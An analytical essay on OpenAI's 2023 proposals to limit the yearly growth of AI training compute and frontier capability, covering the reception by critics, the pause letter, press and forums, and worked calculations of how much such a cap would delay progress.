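That makes the limit irrelevant to Bender's concerns, but it does not make it a bad idea. Compute can be measured without defining AGI, and developers could agree on a yearly growth rate without believing that AGI is near. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem for Altman's proposal to limit growth "at some point". In VentureBeat, a journalist who compared Altman to a "wannabe biblical prophet" complained that there were no metrics for whether anyone had achieved AGI. If the time to slow down depends on how close AGI is,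 every developer can use the lack of an agreed measure as an excuse to wait.

VentureBeat also quoted Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, who agreed with Bender and saw "delusions of grandeur". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, compared the essay to a cult's manifesto. Bashir (2023) was milder in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*. He found the latest models impressive but thought they still had fundamental limitations. He suggested dropping the term AGI and saying directly what one means. None of these criticisms was about how fast training compute should grow.

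The essay also had admirers. VentureBeat collected reactions that included a tweet calling it a "must-read" for anyone who expected to live another twenty years and another thanking Altman for the reassurance. On LessWrong, several readers who disagreed with the plan were glad to see a chief executive write openly about existential risk. One said that believing Altman was sincere made them a hopeless optimist.

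A commenter on Alexander's blog offered a more substantial defense, arguing that many groups were close to the frontier, that some might be working in secret, and that the others would not slow down if OpenAI did. American regulation would not reach other countries, so the commenter thought it better to have at least one developer that cared about alignment among the leaders. This is a decent argument against OpenAI slowing down on its own, but not against an agreement among the leaders, if they can reach one and check that everyone keeps it.

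### How the pause letter used OpenAI's sentence

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI announced GPT-4. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fox News named Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak among the signatories.

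The institute accurately quoted one complete sentence from Altman's essay, including the qualifiers "at some point" and "may be important". The sentence suggested independent review before training and an agreement to limit the growth of compute. The institute left out the neighboring sentences about audits, public standards and government insight. It responded to the quotation with "We agree. That point is now." The next paragraph began with "Therefore" and called for the pause.

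| | Altman's growth limit | The open letter's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "At some point" | Immediately |
| What it restricts | How fast compute for new models grows | Training any system more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Duration | Not stated | At least six months |
| Who takes part | "The most advanced efforts" | All AI labs |
| Enforcement | Not stated | A public and verifiable pause, with a government moratorium if labs do not act quickly |

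The institute argued that the time had come because AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks and labs were racing to build systems nobody could understand or reliably control. These were reasons to act soon, but Altman had not described what would mark that time, so neither the institute nor OpenAI could show whether it had arrived.

The step from a growth limit to a pause is larger, and the "Therefore" does not justify it. If the pause had held the largest training run at Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have been stricter at first, since a limit of one doubling a year would have allowed about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after six months. But if compute then grew fivefold a year once the pause ended, it would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP three years after the start, around seven times what the yearly doubling would allow. The gap would be larger still if developers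 used chips accumulated during the pause to catch up.

The institute gave a better reason for the pause in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later. It hoped the companies would use the six months to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. On this view, the pause would allow time to negotiate lasting rules, which could have included a growth limit. The letter itself asked for shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit and oversee, so it addressed OpenAI's suggestion of review more directly than its suggestion of a growth limit.

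The FAQ also addressed the vagueness of "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute called the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a system's power, and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Such a threshold would have been easier to check than a judgment about capability. But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so setting the threshold at GPT-4's level would have required either OpenAI's cooperation or an outside estimate.

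The institute believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. It cited no lab that had asked for one, though OpenAI's forecasters had predicted that delaying GPT-4 would reduce the danger of a race. It also thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. This may well be right, but it supports a short pause rather than a growth limit lasting many years.

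A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the letter came closer to OpenAI's original suggestion. Its author favored mandatory audits and oversight before dangerous models are trained, rather than pauses, which are hard to enforce. They also thought the ideal response would be more continuous and eventually more ambitious than a single six-month stop. A growth limit fits that description fairly well, although the post did not discuss one.

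Critics of the AGI framing objected to the institute's letter as they had to Altman's essay. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and others, as evidence of the risks. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* replied that the harms are already here and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It urged regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

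### Altman's reply

OpenAI's post of 5 April did not mention the letter but dealt with the same subject. OpenAI defended gradual release, arguing that laboratory tests cannot reveal every use and misuse of a model. It called for regulation to ensure that developers carry out safety evaluations, and acknowledged that some future systems might need more time than the six months it had spent on GPT-4. It also wanted effective global governance, "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". The post did not repeat the suggestion to limit compute growth.

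Altman answered the letter on 13 April, speaking by video at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Fox News, he agreed with "parts of the thrust", particularly moving cautiously and being more rigorous about safety. He gave the months of safety work on GPT-4 as an example. But he did not think the letter was the best way to address the problem.

SiliconANGLE (2023) reported his more specific complaint, that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". The phrase suggests he could imagine needing a pause somewhere. The complaint was reasonable, since "more powerful than GPT-4" is vague, but his own February sentence had even less technical detail. In his reported answer, he did not explain where a pause would be useful or why it was not yet time for developers to limit compute growth.

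He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reports that he called the letter "sort of silly" on this point, because an earlier version had claimed that it was. He added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, and that the letter had left out the safety issues these raised.

On 16 May, The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) added that Altman had told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. A six-month pause starting on the date of the letter would have ended in September, so by Altman's account OpenAI did not intend to start training its next major model during the pause it had declined to join.

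OpenAI's plan to wait was much less than the pause the letter had asked for. OpenAI could change its plan at any time, and the pause would also have covered any other system more powerful than GPT-4. Rivals were free to continue, and The Decoder expected Google to have Gemini, its most powerful system to date, later that year. An agreement would have been useful because it could have bound rivals while OpenAI waited.

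At the same MIT event, Altman said that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways. He was talking about the number of parameters. Training compute also rises with the amount of text, so it can keep growing even if models stop getting bigger, and a limit on it could still be needed. Meyer (2023), writing in Fortune, reported that Altman wanted people to pay less attention to parameter counts and more to "rapidly increasing capability".

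## May 2023: a yearly limit on capability growth and its reception

On 22 May 2023, a month after Altman asked people to pay more attention to capability, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, which proposed limiting capability growth. Altman wrote it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. On 16 May, Altman had suggested to the US Senate that the government license and test models above a threshold of capabilities (The Washington Times, 2023). On 20 May, leaders at the G7 summit in Japan had made international AI standards a priority.

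Romero (2023), in *Superintelligence*, found the word "superintelligence" in only two posts on OpenAI's official blog since 2015, the February essay and the May post. OpenAI used it for future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI, and Romero complained that this explained one undefined term with another. In the May post, OpenAI's founders called it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

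### From compute to capability

The post is about 800 words long, and the growth limit takes up half a sentence. OpenAI wrote that the leading developers needed "some degree of coordination" to keep superintelligence safe and help society absorb it, and that this could happen in many ways. It gave two examples. Major governments could set up a project that many current efforts would join, or "we could collectively agree" that the growth of frontier capability is "limited to a certain rate per year".

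| | February 2023 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What developers would limit | Compute used to create new models | AI capability "at the frontier" |
| Period | Not stated | A year |
| Permitted growth | Not stated | "A certain rate" |
| Who would agree | "The most advanced efforts" | "We" |
| When | "At some point" | Not stated |
| Enforcement | Not stated | "The backing power of a new organization" |
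| Alternative | None | A project set up by governments |
| Role of compute | The thing to limit | A possible threshold for inspection, and something to track |

OpenAI was again firmer about the goal than about the method. In February, Altman had written that coordination to slow down "will likely be important", and in May the founders wrote that developers needed it. The growth limit was now one of many possible ways to coordinate. The founders dropped the words "at some point", but they expected the world to need the new organization only "eventually", so an agreement that relied on its backing would also have to wait.

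A limit on capability also restricts progress that comes from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute does not. If researchers find a way to get the same results with half the compute, a developer under a compute limit can use the saving to train a stronger model, while a developer under a capability limit can only train the permitted model with less compute.

A developer knows before a training run how much compute it will use but learns what the model can do only afterward, so a company could break a capability limit by accident. OpenAI did not explain what the company should do with the model if that happened. It also did not say whether the limit would cover unreleased models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before announcing it, so a limit on released models alone would have let the most capable unreleased models get well ahead of the public ones. Developers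 would also have to agree on how to measure capability, and the post did not propose a method.

The word "we" is also ambiguous, since elsewhere in the post it sometimes means OpenAI and sometimes humanity. The previous sentence is about the leading developers, so they are probably the ones who would agree. But the founders thanked only OpenAI staff and one of its board members for help with the post. In February, Altman had named reviewers from Anthropic and DeepMind, whose companies would have to join any such agreement.

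Like the February proposal, the limit would reduce the leaders' lead. If developers agreed on a capability score, the best system scored 100, and the agreement let the highest score grow by 20% a year, the leader could reach at most 120 within the year. A rival whose best system scored 60 could double its score in that time and also reach 120.

A single government project would avoid this problem, because a project without rivals can set its own pace. Romero noted that at the Senate hearing, Gary Marcus had proposed a similar project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. A LessWrong reader liked the idea for a different reason: the project could keep sharing its technology with all its members, so that no one company or AI system became dominant. Another reader replied that if safe systems take longer to build and cost more than unsafe ones, sharing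 would backfire by giving everyone the means to build unsafe ones.

### The comparison with the nuclear watchdog

OpenAI proposed that "something like an IAEA" back the agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, dates from 1957, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. It works with more than 170 countries and, according to Quartz, helps ensure that they comply with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

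OpenAI's proposed agency would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system and how they secured it. The list of powers ended with "etc." and did not mention the review before training that Altman had suggested in February. The agency would deal only with existential risk, leaving each country to decide other issues, such as what an AI may say.

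Nuclear inspectors track a physical material, and OpenAI hoped that tracking compute and energy use could serve a similar purpose for AI. That same week, Altman said that the world should treat the largest systems at least "as seriously as we treat nuclear material" (Fortune, 2023). However, AI chips can train a new model or run an old one, so an inspector who has counted them still needs to find out how they are being used.

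The comparison with the IAEA fits audits and inspections better than it fits the growth limit. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but it has never had the power to limit how quickly they improve their nuclear technology. An agency enforcing a yearly limit on AI progress would need that kind of power.

Even the IAEA's existing powers are limited. Quartz noted that North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and left in 1994, and that the agency's director general said in 2019 that it was struggling to keep up with inspections. Watson argued in a June 2023 piece for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, that the IAEA model had already failed. International Business Times, citing TechCrunch, said a similar AI body might be unable to shut down a company that broke the rules but could still watch for violations.

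Monitoring without enforcement would still help detect secret cheating, the fear of which is a major reason developers are reluctant to slow down. It would do much less about a company or country that left the agreement openly, as North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The remaining members would have to choose between letting it pull ahead and giving up the limit themselves.

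OpenAI proposed building up to the international agency in stages. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then put those requirements into law before the agency was created. This order works well for audits, since a company can have its models audited even if its rivals refuse. But it works badly for a growth limit, the part of the plan that most needs an international agency, because the limit would have to start without one. A company that accepted a limit alone would fall behind its rivals, and a country that imposed one alone would hold back its own industry while foreign developers continued.

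Some people in the industry preferred to stay at the voluntary stage. *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai are now begging governments* (Prakash, 2023) quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who feared that early government regulation would be too restrictive. He wanted "an agreement among the key players" not to race to the bottom. OpenAI had suggested a similar agreement, but with an organization to enforce it.

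### The exemption for existing systems

OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. It put its current products well below that threshold, writing that the risks of today's systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. It argued that strict rules for such systems would draw attention away from the much more powerful ones to come.

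Drum (2023), in *Should AI be regulated?*, took this as a request for no effective regulation. He thought superintelligence was the better part of 20 years away, so in his view OpenAI was offering to accept regulation of something distant while ChatGPT was left alone. He doubted that anyone could regulate AI effectively and did not claim that Altman was wrong, but he found it disingenuous of Altman to sound so reasonable while "advocating for the Wild West".

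Drum's timeline was longer than OpenAI's, and a rule can be worth preparing years before anyone needs it. He was right, though, that the post's proposal required very little of OpenAI in 2023. The post was also hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony to Congress the week before, in which he recommended licenses for AI models. Quartz found it unclear which models would need a license and which would be exempt. In his written testimony, part of which AI Impacts (2023) reproduced, Altman asked for safety requirements flexible enough to adapt to new technical developments, which also left the details for later.

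The exemption also makes it unclear when the growth limit would begin to apply. In May 2023 the frontier consisted of GPT-4 and a few similar systems, which OpenAI considered too weak to need the agency's oversight. If the yearly limit applied to the frontier at that time, the agency would have no authority over the systems being limited. If it applied only above the threshold, developers could increase capability at any rate until they reached it. OpenAI did not say which it meant. The second reading fits better with the exemption and with the strategy Altman had described to Fridman in March, which was short timelines followed by a slow takeoff.

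### Would a growth limit need global surveillance?

Near the end of the post, OpenAI gave two reasons for building superintelligence despite the danger. It expected the technology to lead to a much better world, and it thought that trying to stop it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". It argued that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls each year, more and more groups are working on it, and technology is already heading toward it. Stopping it would therefore require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work.

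A growth limit avoids some of the problems of enforcing a permanent ban. It has to cover only the few developers at the frontier, whose data centers are hard to hide, rather than everyone who might ever build a superintelligence. Those developers also have less reason to cheat than under a ban, because the agreement lets them keep improving their products.

But falling costs and a growing number of developers complicate a growth limit too, to a degree that depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, and better chips and algorithms halve the cost of reaching a given level of capability each year. Suppose also that each year's permitted advance would multiply the training cost by 1.5 if technology stood still. The actual training cost of a frontier model then falls by a quarter each year (1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75), to about $240 million after five years. If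 the permitted advance would instead multiply the cost by three, the actual cost rises by half each year, to about $7.6 billion after five years.

A strict limit slows progress more than a loose one, but it also makes the frontier cheaper to reach, so inspectors have to watch more developers every year. Under a loose limit, the number of developers stays small. OpenAI's objection to a ban also applies if developers want to progress very slowly for a very long time, but it is weak against a moderate limit lasting several years.

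The argument is also weak against a short pause. For six months, inspectors could enforce a pause on the largest training runs by watching the same data centers they would watch to enforce a growth limit. The press did not always distinguish a pause from a stop. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders were warning against pausing development, but they had written about stopping the creation of superintelligence.

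Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #13*, an issue of his weekly commentary on AI, objected to OpenAI's standard for considering alternatives. He argued that if continuing as before will probably kill everyone, an alternative doesn't have to be guaranteed to work before people consider it. He also thought OpenAI was largely responsible for the difficulty of stopping. He quoted Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, who made this point more sharply by mocking people who say nobody can stop a technology while they are building it themselves.

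Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not say it believed it could manage the risks and explain why, which should be the main reason for going ahead. OpenAI did write that making a superintelligence safe was an open research question. That is candid, but it makes a method for slowing down more important, and OpenAI described its method in half a sentence.

### What the newspapers reported

Most news reports led with the nuclear comparison and mentioned the growth limit further down or not at all. TechCrunch opened by saying that OpenAI wanted an international body like the one for nuclear power, "and fast. But not too fast".

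The Washington Post was one of the outlets that quoted the growth limit, in an article by Ellen Francis that Low (2023) reposted as *OpenAI Supports Regulating AI 'Superintelligence' Which Conveniently Doesnt Exist*. Francis began with the nuclear watchdog and quoted the limit in the second-to-last paragraph. She took "we" to mean the companies, and wrote that OpenAI wanted coordination in the immediate term, though OpenAI's post gave no date. Low's headline was more skeptical than anything in her article, and the condensed version he put at the top mentioned the watchdog but not the growth limit.

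Dexerto's *ChatGPT creators seek regulation to prevent AI apocalypse* also quoted the limit and, unusually, connected it to the proposed monitoring body. The Decoder and AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* paraphrased it accurately. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* described the limit only as "curbs on annual growth rates", without specifying what would be growing.

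Prakash's article in Fortune presented the government project and the nuclear-style agency as OpenAI's two alternatives. In OpenAI's post, the alternative to the government project is the growth limit, and the agency is a separate idea that could support the limit. Prakash did not mention the limit, so her readers would not have learned that OpenAI had suggested slowing anything down. Quartz did not mention it either.

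A week later, the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* summed up the post as a call for cooperation among leading AI makers, more technical research and an international safety organization. This is a fair summary of OpenAI's three main ideas, but "cooperation" is too vague to convey the proposed growth limit. The safety organization was easier to report because it had a familiar model and a list of powers, while the limit had no number, name or precedent.

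### What readers on the forums made of it

The limit was easy to miss even for people who followed AI safety closely. Someone shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, quoting its introduction and seven other passages. One of the seven was OpenAI's sentence about the need for coordination, but the quotation ended just before the sentence containing the growth limit.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion was mostly about tone. One reader asked why OpenAI used euphemisms such as comparing future AI to a large corporation, and suspected that its leaders really expected something more like thousands of years of progress happening very quickly. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI and had given feedback on the post, replied that the language was not euphemistic. He did not love the corporation comparison himself, but saw it as one of several ways to convey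 the stakes. He added that OpenAI was hardly playing down its product by loudly comparing it to nuclear weapons.

The reader was not persuaded and said that Altman had also avoided the largest risks in his Senate testimony. Another commenter, who had worked in corporate research for many years, defended the comparison as accurate. Once an AI can do a researcher's job, a company can run a hundred copies of it around the clock, and some of those copies can work on improving AI.

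Readers could not tell how much restraint the founders were proposing without knowing how fast they expected AI to progress, though nobody in the exchange mentioned this. If OpenAI expected AI to take ten years to match a large corporation, a fairly loose yearly limit might hardly have slowed it. If it expected AI research to speed itself up as the commenter described, the same limit would have cut progress drastically in the final few years.

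The growth limit did come up on LessWrong. One reader had called it "bonkers crazy" that OpenAI thought the best thing it could do was keep making AI smarter as fast as possible. Another thought this unfair and quoted the growth limit as evidence that OpenAI was willing to slow down. This reader thought OpenAI was trying to do the right thing about safety while staying near the front of the race, and was looking for conditions under which it could slow down without making matters worse.

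The critic replied by asking, reasonably, why OpenAI did not also promise to seek an agreement with other labs in the meantime if it wanted an international agency to limit growth. (The critic wrote "compute growth", the February version of the idea.) OpenAI had suggested that companies could voluntarily adopt some of the agency's requirements early, but it did not say that it would do so itself or that it was talking to anyone about it. The quotation shows that the founders were willing to publicly discuss slowing down, which was more than many companies did, but it is weak evidence that they were preparing to slow down.

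Another reader doubted that such an agreement was possible. They accepted that people could in principle "slow and meter progress" so that no overhang built up, but considered this even harder than alignment. In their view, there were at least some decent suggestions for aligning AI, but none as promising for getting nearly everyone to pass up a huge opportunity.

Romero was similarly pessimistic. He expected any plan that needed coordination to fail, because many people did not believe superintelligence was a threat or even a possibility. He still found the growth limit interesting, provided it left smaller and open-source efforts alone. But he wondered how much OpenAI believed in it, given that the company had rejected the six-month pause. Brockman had used the overhang argument in an April TED talk to defend releasing models step by step, and Romero asked why the same argument did not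 apply to a limit on growth.

The overhang objection also applies to the capability limit, in one respect more strongly than to the February proposal. Under a compute limit, developers accumulate chips they are not allowed to use for training, but they can use better algorithms immediately. A capability limit bars them from using either to exceed the permitted level, so both are available when the agreement ends. OpenAI could have answered that a limit allowing steady progress leaves a smaller overhang than a complete stop, but the post did not discuss overhang.

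Mowshowitz quoted the whole post but did not comment on the growth limit. Despite his objections, he thought the post was about as good as anyone could reasonably expect, apart from its lack of concrete detail. He was more worried that nobody was drafting laws. He also passed on a warning from the writer Brian Chau that a vague proposal could lead the US government to restrict people's access to AI while subsidizing its development. Mowshowitz answered that Altman had been clear about wanting to restrict the training of large new models and leave new uses of small ones alone. That was a reasonable reading of Altman's position, but the post gave no threshold or rate that a legislator could have written into law.

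### The UN Secretary-General's response

On 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) connected his remarks to OpenAI's proposal, which it summarized as calling for a body that could restrict deployment, check compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power.

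Guterres's remarks are more guarded in the transcript, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He stressed that only member states could create such an agency. He liked the IAEA because it was a solid, knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He had recently met Altman and found it interesting that developers were the first to ask for regulation, though he said it was unclear what some of them meant by it.

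His support therefore did not extend to the growth limit. No one at the briefing raised it, and it would need an agency with much stronger powers than the one he praised. OpenAI remained interested in a global body. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that the company would support one led by the US with China as a member.

Guterres also warned that the field moves so quickly that rules governments set today will probably soon be out of date. He was talking about digital technology in general, but a yearly limit on capability would be especially vulnerable to this problem, because governments would have to revise the permitted rate as they learned more about the risks. Each revision would reopen the argument over how fast the leading companies should be allowed to advance.

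## What the proposals left undecided

The leading developers would have to settle at least eight terms before they could put either of OpenAI's proposals into practice. OpenAI's February 2023 essay and May 2023 post briefly address some of these terms and omit the rest.

| Term | What the parties would have to choose | February 2023 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A company's largest training run, its total compute, the industry's total, or a measure of capability | "Compute used for creating new models" | "AI capability at the frontier" |
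| Starting level | The amount permitted at the outset | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rate | The permitted growth per year or per generation | Nothing | "A certain rate per year" |
| Parties | Which developers, in which countries | "The most advanced efforts" | "We" |
| Trigger | The date or event that starts the limit | "At some point" | Nothing |
| Verification | Who checks, and what they may see | Nothing | A new organization, which might track compute and energy use |
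| Penalties | What happens to a developer that exceeds the limit | Nothing | The organization's "backing power" |
| End date | When the limit lapses, or how to revise it | Nothing | Nothing |

The terms depend on one another, so leaving one undecided makes others harder to settle. A limit on the growth rate can't be applied without a starting level, and OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret. If an agreement allowed one doubling a year and set the starting level twice too high, every developer would get an extra year of growth. OpenAI said in the GPT-4 report that it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it, which might have been a way to establish the figure in confidence.

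The phrase "the most advanced efforts" needs a definition. In a 2024 review of training compute, Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest at its release. Its previous definition had produced a noticeably slower growth trend. Negotiators who wanted to limit growth to, say, half the usual rate would first have to agree on which models to measure.

### A worked example

Suppose the agreement covers each developer's largest training run. The cap is then

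C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ

Here C(t) is the compute of the largest training run a developer may carry out t years after the agreement begins, C₀ is the starting limit and g is the permitted annual growth factor. The numbers below are illustrative, since OpenAI proposed none. They start from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a common estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and assume that compute would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range Epoch AI recommended in 2024.

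Without a cap, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the largest training run after three years is 2 × 10²⁵ × 4.5³, or about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With a cap of one doubling a year, it is 2 × 10²⁵ × 2³, or 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A capped developer needs about 6.5 years to grow 91-fold and reach the uncapped figure, so the cap delays it by about 3.5 years. If uncapped growth is fivefold a year, as the newest estimate suggests, the delay is about four years.

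These figures leave out improvements in algorithms and data, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year without the cap (4.5 × 3) and sixfold with it (2 × 3). A capped developer then takes about 4.4 years (3 × log 13.5 ÷ log 6) to reach the level an uncapped developer reaches in three, so the delay falls from 3.5 years to 1.4.

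The threefold figure comes from a study in which Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold a year from the falling prices of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. This estimate is weaker support than it seems, because running a model can become cheaper for reasons that don't make training cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times.

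Newer estimates are often higher. In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho estimated the gain at around tenfold a year, including training after the first stage, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy". The table shows the calculation repeated across that range, assuming that each year uncapped compute grows fivefold and capped compute doubles.

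| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute without the cap | Effective compute with the cap | Delay in reaching the uncapped three-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× a year | 2× a year | 4.0 years |
| 2× | 10× a year | 4× a year | 2.0 years |
| 3× | 15× a year | 6× a year | 1.5 years |
| 10× | 50× a year | 20× a year | 0.9 years |
| 50× | 250× a year | 100× a year | 0.6 years |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which matches the second row. The same cap might therefore delay progress by two years or by less than one, depending on the growth rate, which specialists cannot estimate to within a factor of ten.

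To keep effective compute growing sixfold a year while efficiency rose tenfold, negotiators would have to shrink the largest permitted training run by 40% every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments have to keep lowering their thresholds as dangerous models need less compute, and how developers can eventually train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors. A compute limit can delay dangerous models, but on these figures it becomes less effective over time.

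### Would a cap slow better algorithms too?

The calculation assumes efficiency gains would continue at the same speed under a cap, but they may not. Ho points out that some methods save much more compute at large scale than at small scale. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may therefore come from using a few old ideas on bigger computers, and a cap would slow that part.

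A second reason is that researchers need compute to find better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this relationship. In the model, capability depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as developers run experiments. Because good ideas get harder to find, the compute for experiments has to keep growing just to maintain the same rate of improvement. If research compute grows half as fast on a log scale, so does algorithmic efficiency.

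In the worked example, the length of the delay depends heavily on whether the cap covers experiments as well as the largest training run. Capping compute growth at twofold a year instead of 4.5-fold cuts its logarithmic growth to 46% of the former rate. If the cap also covers experiments, efficiency gains fall from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold, and the delay returns to 3.5 years. The delay stays near 1.4 years if the cap covers only the largest training run and experiments continue as before.

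The model leaves out some ways around a cap. It assumes that compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress, so it excludes the possibility that AI systems could speed up AI research by thinking of better ideas. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its predictions on two families of AI models and found a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some leveling off at the top of that range, but they did not regard this as decisive.

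*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives another reason to think a cap would have worked. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers added only a factor of 7.5. If those numbers are right, the true delay would be toward the top of the table. GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute, is evidence against this.

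### Which compute to count

OpenAI wrote of "compute used for creating new models", which could mean the final training run alone or also everything that leads up to it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models it never released. Final runs accounted for 12% of this kind of spending at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. Final runs use chips more efficiently, so their share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending. Even so, a cap on final runs alone would leave most of the compute used to create new models unrestricted.

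Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, has made the compute used in the final training run harder to count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth as much compute in pretraining, the first stage of training. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new techniques, a model that costs $20 million to pretrain could perform equally well after the same $2 million of further training.

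A cap that started at GPT-4's training compute and doubled every year would not have prevented much of the progress that followed. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the next two and a half years used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. One of them was o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025, when the cap would have allowed more than four times GPT-4's compute. Three months later, xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about five times what the cap would have allowed, but Epoch AI scores its general capability at almost exactly the same level as o3's.

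Developers use existing models to write training material for new ones. A cap would need a rule on whether this counts as training the new model or running the old one. It would also need a rule for the compute a model uses while answering, since a model that reasons for longer often gives better answers without further training.

Limiting a company's total compute would close most of these gaps, but it would also limit the compute used to serve customers, which is much of the total. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If the limit were one doubling a year, OpenAI might have to turn customers away or stop training.

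Outsiders would find it easier to estimate total compute than how much of it goes to each use. Epoch AI already tracks large data centers through satellite images and permits, but these do not show what the chips are doing.

A limit on each run also does not limit how many runs a company carries out. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 such runs in a month. A limit on the industry's total compute would address this, but someone would have to divide that total among companies.

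A limit on the largest training run relies on the view that AI progress depends on what the single best-funded team can do. In a note to his 2018 analysis of compute trends, Garfinkel had raised the question of whether progress depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher. If it does, he wrote, data on the largest projects is a relatively poor guide to future progress.

### Who would gain from the limit

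The parties would also have to choose whether to give every developer the same growth factor or the same ceiling. Suppose one company's largest training run uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its rival's uses a quarter of that. If both may double their compute each year, the leader still has four times as much after three years, 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP against 4 × 10²⁵.

The common growth factor lengthens the leader's lead in time. The rival needs about 11 months to reach the leader's present level if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, but two years if it may only double each year.

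Under a common ceiling, the rival can grow at full speed until it catches up with the leader. If the ceiling starts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and doubles each year, catching up takes about 20 months, after which both companies have the same allowance. OpenAI's February wording, a limit on "the rate of growth of compute", fits a common growth factor better, while its May wording, about growth at the frontier, fits a common ceiling.

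The leading company's rivals would resist a growth factor because it would keep them behind, and the leader would resist a ceiling because it would let them catch up. It is also unclear how a growth factor would apply to a company with no earlier model. xAI had not released any models when OpenAI made its proposals, yet two years later it carried out the largest known training run.

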